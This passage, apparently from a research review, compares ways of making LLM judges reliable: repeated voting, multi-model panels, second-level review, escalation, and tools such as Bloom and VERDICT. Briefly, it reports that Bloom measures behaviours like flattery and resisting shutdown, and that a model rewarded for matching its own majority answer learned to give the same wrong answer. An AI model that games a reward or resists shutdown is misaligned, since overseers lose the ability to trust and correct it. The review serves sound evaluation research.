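In the last column, the first few votes remove slips faster than they reinforce the misunderstandings. After five votes, hardly any slips remain, and further votes mostly make uncertain errors certain.

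To get the other 20 items right, a developer needs a model that makes different mistakes from the judge. If many votes have brought the judge to 80% accuracy, and a reviewer from another model family then corrects 10 of the 20 wrong verdicts but overturns 4 of the 80 right ones, accuracy rises to 86%. A reviewer built on the judge's own model would probably misread the same clause. When Biskupski and Kleber had models correct their own verdicts, the models mostly made them worse.

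Voting and review can be combined, but voting first makes the reviewer's job harder. Under the overturning rule, the reviewer's catch rate has to exceed 2.8 times its false-alarm rate when the verdicts it reviews are 74% accurate, and four times when they are 80% accurate.

### How often a judge disagrees with itself

The benefit of repeating a judgment depends on how many of the judge's errors are random slips. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair. This instability was concentrated in a minority of pairs: the median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge had eight pairs above 20%.

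A single call matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time. It took 3 trials on average to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. For the 15 least stable pairs, 15 trials gave 90%, and even 50 weren't enough for 95%. (The paper's abstract gives 15 trials for these pairs without mentioning that this is for the lower target.)

These figures measure stability, not accuracy, although Yagubyan counts every minority verdict as incorrect when estimating how many results on a benchmark are wrong. For the invented judge above, five votes match the long-run majority 99% of the time but are right only 79.5% of the time. The flip rates may also be higher than usual because both answers in a pair were typically good, scoring above 9 out of 10 on average.

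Taking the majority of fifty votes also didn't remove any bias the judges had. GPT-4o-mini's majority favored answer A on 21 of the 29 pairs. Yagubyan interprets this as a preference for the first position, but GPT-4o-mini had also written every answer A, so it may have favored its own answers. Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and the two judges' majorities disagreed on 7 of the 29 pairs, but a developer who repeats one prompt with one model would not detect any of these problems.

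Setting the temperature to zero, which turns off random sampling, makes judges more stable but doesn't eliminate flips. It cut the flip rates to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 pairs ten times at temperature zero. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 of them. On the other ten, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. But the same system won overall in every run. Repetition may therefore add little for someone who only wants to know which of two systems is better, at least when the gap between them is clear.

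*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) does have human labels, so its results show how voting affects accuracy. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, contains 2,458 cases in which a judge decides whether a research report or a coding agent's transcript meets one specific requirement. The researchers had six models vote repeatedly on a fifth of the benchmark. Scores improved in both domains, and more for coding transcripts, but most of the gain came within three to five votes. The researchers attribute the plateau to the judge's consistent errors, as in the example above.

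Changing the prompt sometimes had a large effect too. A stricter prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding transcripts by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Testing prompts against labelled cases may therefore be a better use of the first few extra calls than adding a tenth vote.

### How many independent votes a panel contains

A panel of different models can correct stable errors if its members make them on different items. How much the members overlap is usually expressed as an effective number of votes:

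n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if all the judges fail on exactly the same items. At ρ = 0.4, nine judges are equivalent to 2.1 independent votes, and no panel, however large, exceeds 2.5.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes. In two of the three datasets, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. The study took the majority choice of 100 human annotators as the correct label.

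| Dataset | Best single judge | Panel of nine | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (three labels) | 71.8% | 72.0% | about 94% |
| SNLI (three labels) | 84.2% | 77.7% | about 92% |
| AlphaNLI (two labels) | 91.2% | 88.7% | about 96% |

The prediction keeps each judge's own error pattern and allows for some items being harder than others. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (about 9%). Complicated voting rules helped little. The established methods Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy, even with access to the right labels.

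The comparison with the best judge is somewhat unfair to panels, because a developer without labels doesn't know which judge is best. On MNLI the nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the panel beat a judge picked at random by 4.5 points. The datasets also include many items on which the annotators disagreed, and a judge's "error" on those items may be a defensible reading.

Models that answer questions show a similar pattern. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, and the best model 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote doesn't show which one, and some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

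### Better judges share more of their errors

Newer models don't seem to solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on pairs of answers with a known preference.

| Panel | Average accuracy of members | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
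| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Three independent judges that are each right 92% of the time would be right about 98% of the time by majority vote, but these three reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, about safety, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, while the individual judges averaged 71%. Models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had earlier found the same link between accuracy and shared errors in public benchmark results. It also describes two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

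The last row of the table shows that independent errors don't guarantee an accurate panel. The small models' errors were almost unrelated to those of the six frontier models, so adding the small models doubled the effective number of votes. But the panel of three frontier models was still more accurate, because the small models were wrong so often. Hossain and colleagues stress that the effective number of votes measures lost information and doesn't predict accuracy.

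Some of the correlation between strong judges may come from wrong labels. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge made independent mistakes on another 4% of pairs, each judge would appear to be about 92% accurate, and the judges' apparent errors would correlate at about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues report that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges. But those judges already disagreed with over a third of the labels, so the result is weaker evidence about strong judges.

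RuVerBench reports more encouraging results for panels and for reviewers from other families. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding transcripts. If overlap means the errors two judges share as a fraction of all the errors either makes, 16% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 at error rates near 8%, while a correlation of 0.56 would mean an overlap of about 42%. Peng and colleagues found that, on coding transcripts, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as mandatory, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. The labels also came from two independent rounds of human annotation, with disagreements settled afterwards, which should leave fewer wrong labels to inflate the overlap. The correlation therefore seems to depend heavily on the task, and developers have to measure it on their own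 labelled cases.

Shared errors also make comparisons between systems look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues drew random samples of 100 pairs from one subset and had ten judges vote on each pair. In 28% of the samples, the difference between the two sides was statistically significant when the 1,000 votes were treated as separate observations, but not when each pair was treated as one observation. The same caution applies to repeated calls to one judge, which add votes but no new items.

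### When agreement hides the error

If agreement is weak evidence, a developer needs some other sign that a verdict is unreliable. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, propose a risk score for each verdict of a panel. It doesn't test repetition under identical conditions. On two of their five benchmarks, they asked five judges to compare each pair of answers under six conditions, made up of both orders of the answers and three versions of the rubric (standard, strict, and one that asks for evidence first). The score combines three signals:

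- how evenly the panel's preference is split;
- how uncertain each judge is, and how far its confidence departs from what the other judges' responses predict;
- how much the judges' preferences shift when the order or rubric changes.

The score needs no trusted labels. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the panels' majority verdicts were wrong 27% of the time. Among the half that the score ranked safest, 14.7% were wrong, compared with 17.4% for the best of four simpler measures. The advantage is modest, and the two benchmarks with all six conditions had only 83 and 40 test items, so their individual results are noisy.

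Changing the conditions can expose an error that counting votes would miss. In one comparison from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers, all the judges chose the same answer, but the human preference was for the other one. The judges' preference was unusually sensitive to the order of the answers, and the risk score was 0.967 out of 1. A developer who planned to call a judge twice could therefore learn more by swapping the order of the answers for the second call than by repeating the first.

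### Sixteen votes or a critique

*ScalePRM* contains the most direct comparison between voting and second-level review. To train a model that finds mistakes in solutions to maths problems, the researchers needed labels showing which steps were right. Qwen3-32B produced these labels in several ways. In the voting versions, it verified each solution 16 times, and the majority decided either the overall verdict or the label of each step. In the critique version, which is full-record review by the judge's own model, it verified the solution once, criticised that verification with the problem and solution in view, and merged the two into a final set of labels.

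The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-14B on about 63,000 examples from each method, once with step labels only and once with written explanations as well. The table shows the trained models' scores on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the first mistake. F1 here is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones.

| How the labels were made | Model calls per solution | F1, labels only | F1, with explanations |
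|---|---|---|---|
| One verification | 1 | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Critique | 3 | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| 16 votes on the overall verdict | 16 | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| 16 votes on the verdict, then critique | 18 | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| 16 votes on each step | 16 | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| One verification with the correct answer supplied | 1 | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Voting on each step did best, even better than giving the verifier the correct answer. The researchers think a known answer led the verifier to approve flawed steps whenever the final result was right. With three calls instead of 16, critique achieved about half of the improvement from step votes for the labels-only model and two fifths for the other. A fair test would compare the reviewer with three votes, but the experiment doesn't include that comparison. RuVerBench suggests three votes might already capture much of the benefit of 16.

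Adding critique after voting raised F1 by 0.3 points in one version and lowered it by 1.3 in the other. Review by the same model apparently helped little once voting had removed the slips. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these scores, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

F1 measures the trained model, not the labels. A model trained on 63,000 examples can average out some random labelling mistakes but will learn consistent ones, so noticeably better labels can change F1 only slightly. The researchers checked the labels directly on 75 solutions they had annotated themselves. Step votes matched their annotations on 89% of the steps, and single verifications matched on 76%. They don't report agreement for critique.

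The experiment covers only mathematics, and every method in it reuses a single verifier, so it doesn't test a reviewer that makes different errors. It shows that repeated verification can make up for a smaller model. Qwen2.5-14B with step votes reached an F1 of 65.1, compared with 63.9 for a single verification by the 32-billion-parameter model.

Agreement also stops being useful when a model is rewarded for it. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model to solve problems by rewarding it for matching the majority answer among its own 16 attempts. After 150 training steps its accuracy collapsed because it had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

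### Letting a second model choose the votes

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines voting with review. Its judge, DeepSeek-GRM, writes principles suited to the question, criticises each answer against them and scores the answers from 1 to 10. The system runs the judge up to 32 times, shuffling the answers each time. A second model, the "meta reward model", rates how likely each judgment is to be correct, and the system adds up the scores from only the better-rated half.

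Suppose four judgments score two answers as follows:

| Judgment | Answer A | Answer B | Rank by the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 4 |

Answer B wins the plain vote by 26 to 25, and three of the four judgments favor it. If only the two best-rated judgments count, answer A wins by 14 to 11. A reviewer that selects judgments by quality can therefore let a minority win, as the minority veto for programming feedback does with a fixed number of objections.

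This avoids the 80% limit in principle. On each of the 20 hard items, the invented judge is right in one run out of ten, so 32 runs have a 97% chance of including at least one right verdict. That alone is not much use when there are only two possible verdicts, because 32 coin tosses would almost certainly include the right one too. The second model has to recognise better reasoning, and if it misreads the same clause as the judge, it will discard the runs that reached the right verdict.

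DeepSeek-GRM scored 69.9 overall on four benchmarks with one run and 71.0 with plain voting over 32 runs. Liu and colleagues report that the second model improved results further. An earlier test of theirs suggests why selection might matter. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o scored 76.1 without principles, 75.9 with principles it had written itself, and 77.8 with only those principles that had led to correct scores. That test used the correct labels to filter the principles, so it shows what good selection could achieve, not what a model would achieve.

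### Sending uncertain cases to another judge

Instead of adding a second opinion to every verdict, a developer can ask for one only when the judge seems unsure. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, do this with a sequence of increasingly strong judges:

1. A cheap judge compares two answers five times. Each prompt includes a few example preferences from a different human annotator, so the runs simulate five people.
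2. The average probability of the winning verdict serves as the judge's confidence. If the simulated annotators disagree, confidence is low.
3. If confidence is above a threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise a stronger judge takes the case.
4. If even the strongest judge isn't confident enough, the system gives no verdict.

The method sets its thresholds using cases with human labels. It starts at the strictest setting and lowers a threshold for as long as there is statistical confidence that the accepted verdicts agree with the human majority at the rate the developer asked for.

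On a set of summaries with a target of 90% agreement, the method used 500 labelled cases and gave a verdict on 55.7% of the rest. It met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, while GPT-4 never met it when judging every case. Accepting only verdicts to which GPT-4 assigned a probability of at least 90% met the target in 42% of splits. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, with a target of 80%, the method gave a verdict on 79.1% of cases, and 88.1% of those verdicts came from cheaper models.

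It isn't clear how much the simulated people matter. Jung and colleagues repeated the procedure with random preferences in the examples. On one dataset, GPT-4's AUROC for telling right verdicts from wrong ones was 0.642 with its ordinary probability, 0.705 with random preferences and 0.723 with real ones, so most of the gain came from varying the prompt. On the summaries, the corresponding figures were 0.731, 0.734 and 0.755, so random preferences hardly helped.

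The stronger judge starts afresh instead of reviewing the first verdict, so it can't anchor on that verdict. But the method only works if a judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong. The invented judge is equally confident whether it is right or wrong. It gives its usual verdict 90% of the time on both easy and hard items, so five runs are unanimous on 59% of each group, and keeping only unanimous verdicts leaves accuracy at 80%. The labelled cases would at least expose this, because disagreement with humans would stay near 20% at every threshold. A developer who had asked for 90% agreement would get no verdicts from that judge.

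The guarantee applies only to the accepted verdicts as a group, and only if new cases resemble the labelled ones. It also covers only agreement with the human majority, so it can't correct that majority's mistakes.

### What each method costs

The number of calls is a poor measure of compute when the evidence is long. In RuVerBench, research reports average 7,100 tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) and coding transcripts average 49,400. Five votes on an average-length transcript require reading about 247,000 tokens. One judgment and one full-record review require about 99,000, while a verdict-only review adds almost nothing to the original 49,400. Verdict-only review is therefore appealing for long transcripts, but these are also where a short rationale is likely to leave out the most evidence.

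Caching narrows the gap, because a provider that stores the processed transcript can charge less for further calls to the same model. It doesn't help a reviewer from another model family, which has to process the transcript itself. Putting several requirements into one call also saves tokens, but it made judges less accurate. Every model that Peng and colleagues tested on coding transcripts lost points, often more than ten, when it checked four or five requirements at once.

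Votes can run in parallel, so five take about as long as the slowest one. A reviewer has to wait for the judge's verdict, which roughly doubles the delay. The table applies this comparison to one coding transcript of average length. It leaves out instructions and output, and gives latency as the number of calls that have to run one after another.

| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Latency | Errors it can remove | Typical failure |
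|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 1 | 49,000 | 1 | None | Slips and misreadings both remain |
| Five votes by one judge | 5 | 247,000 | 1 | Random slips | Confirms the judge's stable errors |
| Panel of three models | 3 | 148,000 | 1 | Slips, and errors that only one model makes | Shared errors look like consensus, and weak members outvote a strong one |
| Verdict-only review | 2 | Just over 49,000 | 2 | Contradictions and false sums in the rationale | Accepts a consistent rationale based on wrong or missing evidence |
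| Full-record review by another model | 2 | 99,000 | 2 | Errors the reviewer doesn't share | Spoils right verdicts, or defers to wrong ones |
| Critique and merge by the same model | 3 | 99,000 to 148,000 | 3 | Slips and some overlooked mistakes | Repeats the judge's misreadings |
| 32 votes with a model that selects them | 64 | Up to 3.2 million | 2 | Slips, and stable errors if a better judgment is among the votes | Selects persuasive judgments over correct ones |
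| Three judges in sequence, five runs each | 5 to 15 | 247,000 to 741,000, plus the examples | 1 to 3 | Errors on cases where the judge is unsure | Confident errors never reach the stronger judge |

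## Second-level review in evaluation tools and pipelines

Working tools often combine several of these methods in one pipeline, and their documentation usually reports only how well the whole pipeline performed, so it is hard to tell what the review step contributed.

### Judging, verifying and pooling

*VERDICT* (Kalra and Tang, 2025) presents an open-source library from Haize Labs for building such pipelines. A developer defines and chains "units", most of which are model calls with a prompt and a fixed set of allowed answers. Each unit receives the previous one's output, and its prompt can also include the original material. The same chain can therefore do verdict-only or full-record review, depending on what the second prompt includes.

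One of the paper's pipelines has a second-level reviewer. It decides whether answers to professional questions, for example in medicine or law, are factual, using a dataset called ExpertQA that experts have labelled:

1. GPT-4o judges an answer and explains its verdict.
2. A second call to GPT-4o checks that judgment.
3. The pipeline runs this chain three times and pools the three results.

The pipeline was right 79.17% of the time, compared with 64.67% for GPT-4o alone and 69.91% for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. The same pipeline built on the smaller GPT-4o-mini reached 67.72%.

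A gain of 14.5 points is far better than anything Biskupski and Kleber found when models corrected their own verdicts. But part of it may come from other differences. The pipeline also asks for explanations and makes six calls instead of one, and the single-judge figures come from a public leaderboard, which may have used a different prompt. Kalra and Tang don't report a run with only the verification step removed. The pooling rule, which they describe as taking the maximum of the three results, could also matter. If "factual" counts as the higher value, one favorable result is enough to pass an answer, which makes the pipeline more lenient whatever the verifier does.

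The paper's other two benchmarks don't test verification, because their pipelines have no verifier. On XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe prompts, a reasoning step followed by two judges scored 96.44%, two prompts better than GPT-4o's 96.00%. On JudgeBench, four units generated arguments for and against the two answers before a judge chose between them. This pipeline scored 63.55%, seven points above GPT-4o alone but slightly below a single call to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

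### Reviewing a bug report

In the pipeline that Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built for olympiad proofs, the reviewer checks a list of reported errors:

1. A model writes a solution and then tries to improve it.
2. The model, now prompted as a verifier, goes through the solution step by step and writes a "bug report" that lists critical errors and gaps in the justification.
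3. An optional review deletes any reported issue that isn't a real one.
4. The model revises its solution using the report, and the cycle returns to step 2.
5. The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times.

Like DeepSeek's trained meta-verifier, the optional review can remove a false objection but can't catch an error that the verifier missed. The repeated runs are meant to do that. Suppose each run misses a fatal error 20% of the time, objects to a sound proof 10% of the time, and errs independently of the other runs. A flawed proof would then pass all five runs only 0.03% of the time, but a sound one would pass only 59% of the time. Now suppose a reviewer checks each run's report and deletes half of the false objections and a tenth of the genuine ones. Sound proofs would pass 77% of the time, and flawed ones only 0.17%. So this kind of review is most useful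 where a single objection can block a good answer. As at DeepSeek, repeated runs don't help with errors that the verifier can't recognise.

These rates are invented because Huang and Yang have no measurements of the verifier's accuracy. Their impression from long use is that it seldom misses critical errors and sometimes flags gaps that mathematicians wouldn't count as gaps.

The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. The same models scored between 21% and 38% in an outside evaluation where each picked the best of 32 solutions it had written. Huang and Yang credit the pipeline for the difference, which seems fair, especially since Gemini's score also rose from 57.7% to 94.5% in an independent test on a university competition. But the pipeline also gives the model more tokens to reason with. Gemini almost always used up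 its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens on the first attempt, and the solutions improved noticeably in the self-improvement step, before any verification. None of these scores isolates the effect of reviewing the bug report.

### A meta-judge for a whole set of transcripts

Both of those pipelines review one case at a time. Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic, instead has a meta-judge that reviews a whole set of cases. Researchers use Bloom to measure how often a model shows a particular behavior, such as flattery or resisting shutdown. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) explain that one model works out what the behavior involves, writes scenarios that might bring it out, and plays the user while the tested model responds. Researchers can also use a different model for each stage. A judge then reads each transcript and scores the behavior from 1 to 10, along with other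 qualities such as how realistic the scenario was.

The last stage is a meta-judge. According to Gupta and colleagues, it receives the judge's "scores and summaries" and writes a report on the whole set, including which kinds of scenario brought out the behavior. Anthropic's announcement adds that the meta-judge scores the set on qualities such as diversity. By this description, it does verdict-only review across many verdicts. Neither document mentions any power to change an individual score.

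Gupta and colleagues tested whether the meta-judge could detect how varied a set of conversations was. They generated six sets of 50 conversations, changing how many scenarios were distinct and how many were small variations on another. The meta-judge's diversity ratings closely followed the number of distinct scenarios. Summaries should be enough for this task, since repeated scenarios produce similar summaries. The researchers also quote the meta-judge's reports on models with and without instructions to behave unusually, and those reports usually describe the difference well. They didn't test whether the meta-judge detects wrong scores.

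One of the quoted meta-judge reports concerns a model that the researchers had told to show a trait called "animal welfare". The documentation for Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a later implementation of the tool, defines this trait as expressing strong animal-welfare values and guiding the user accordingly. Yet the report described weaknesses that "could enable significant animal harm". The model may have abandoned its instructions under pressure, or the meta-judge may have treated low scores for an unusual trait as a moral failing. The report needs checking against the transcripts because it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

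Petri Bloom makes such checks easier because the judge's explanations link to the messages that support its conclusion. The documentation lists three roles for running an evaluation (the model that plays the user, the model being tested and the judge), but no meta-judge.

### What twenty verdicts show that one can't

Suppose a judge checks whether a customer-service agent gave personal data to someone who shouldn't have it. It flags a transcript because the agent "disclosed the customer's home address". A verdict-only reviewer has no grounds to object from that flag alone. But if it reads 20 verdicts and finds eight flags with almost the same reason, the judge may be misapplying the rule, perhaps by flagging the agent for repeating an address that the customer has just typed.

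The table compares three explanations using invented numbers. It assumes that the judge catches every real leak and that real leaks occur in 10% of conversations if they are rare and 40% if they are common.

| Explanation | Share of transcripts flagged | Probability beforehand | After one flag | After 8 flags in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the rule correctly, leaks are rare | 10% | 80% | 50% | 1% |
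| Judge misreads the rule, leaks are rare | 40% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Judge reads the rule correctly, leaks are common | 40% | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The harmless explanation is still the most likely after one flag, but it is almost ruled out after eight. A bad judge and a bad agent remain equally likely because either would produce the same number of flags, so reading more labels would never show which is responsible. The repeated reason doesn't help either, if an agent that really leaks addresses would lead to the same wording.

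Reading three of the flagged transcripts would probably show whether the judge is misreading the rule. If it is, only a quarter of its flags are real leaks, so the chance that all three are real is about 1.6%. If even one isn't a leak, the judge is misreading the rule, at least under the assumptions in the table.

The information limit on verdict-only review still applies here to the whole set of reports. The other 19 reports can show how the judge tends to read the rule, which affects how much to trust its first verdict, but they can't supply the facts the judge left out.

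Gupta and colleagues faced a similar choice between explanations. They instructed models to show ten different quirks, and for nine of them Bloom's scores clearly separated the instructed model from the ordinary one. For self-promotion, the two scored about the same. The researchers read the transcripts and found that this was because the ordinary model promoted itself just as much, not because the judge had failed to recognise self-promotion.

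### Screening judges before experts see them

Some patterns across many verdicts can be found without a reviewer model. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, used ordinary statistics to compare five judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Each judge scored 1,200 pieces of feedback on seven criteria, such as correctness and safety. The procedure has six stages:

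1. Define the criteria, and leave checks against known facts to code.
2. Look for missing, duplicated, off-scale or constant scores.
3. Compare judges that run on local hardware with two commercial ones.
4. Test whether any judge favors models from its own family.
5. Test whether the choice between two coaching models depends on the judge.
6. Compare the remaining judge with human experts.

In the second stage, two judges stood out for giving full marks to every response in a set. GPT-6.1 Sol did this for instruction following in four of the six sets of 200 responses, and Granite-4.2-30B did it for relevance in two. The responses may all have been good, or the judges may have missed flaws.

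A batch of 35 bad responses helped tell these apart. They came from a coaching model that sometimes ran on until it hit the length limit, and nearly all of them ended in repeated, unrelated or fabricated text. GPT-6.1 Sol's average for instruction following dropped from 0.99 on the normal responses to 0.71 on these, so it could recognise a failure. Granite's average for relevance hardly moved (0.99 and 0.98), while the other four judges' averages fell by 0.37 to 0.55. Constant scores therefore look much more worrying for Granite than for GPT-6.1 Sol.

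GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 121 of 400 responses for hallucination, and no other judge agreed with 39 of those flags. A majority vote would dismiss these 39, but DeShong and colleagues point out that they could be real errors the other judges missed, and plan to have experts review them.

The third stage is fairly easy to pass. A local judge passes if, on at least four of the seven criteria, its rank correlation with the commercial judges isn't detectably lower than their correlation with each other, which was only 0.34 to 0.58. A smaller sample would also make passing easier, because a real difference would be harder to detect. Two of the three local judges passed, but DeShong and colleagues state that passing doesn't show a local judge is equivalent to the commercial ones.

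They also say the screening doesn't validate any judge, and they haven't yet carried out the sixth stage. Even the correctness scores come from comparing the feedback with reference answers that Claude wrote and no expert checked. The screening can save experts from spending time on a judge like Granite, but it can't replace the experts' grades.

### Measuring what the review stage adds

Observing these tools in use shows that second-level review is feasible, what it costs and what kinds of problem it flags. In the ExpertQA pipeline, for example, it doubles the number of calls from three to six per answer. To find out whether the review stage caused an improvement, a developer has to compare versions of the pipeline on the same labelled cases:

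| Version of the ExpertQA pipeline | Calls per answer | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| One judge with the pipeline's own prompt | 1 | The starting point |
| Three judges, pooled | 3 | The effect of voting |
| Three judges, each checked by a verifier, pooled | 6 | The effect of verification |
| Six judges, pooled | 6 | Whether more votes would have done as well |

The first two versions need no extra calls, because the full pipeline already produces three unreviewed verdicts. A developer only has to save them before the verifier runs, and can then also use them to calculate the verifier's catch rate and false-alarm rate. The last version needs three more calls per answer. It also needs a fair pooling rule, since six judges have more chances than three to produce one favorable result.

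Mathematicians could check which of the issues deleted in the olympiad pipeline were real errors. Bloom's meta-judge doesn't change any scores, so it needs a different test. Researchers could give the judge a wrong definition of the behavior in half of the sets, while the meta-judge keeps the right one, and count how often the meta-judge's report mentions the problem in each half.
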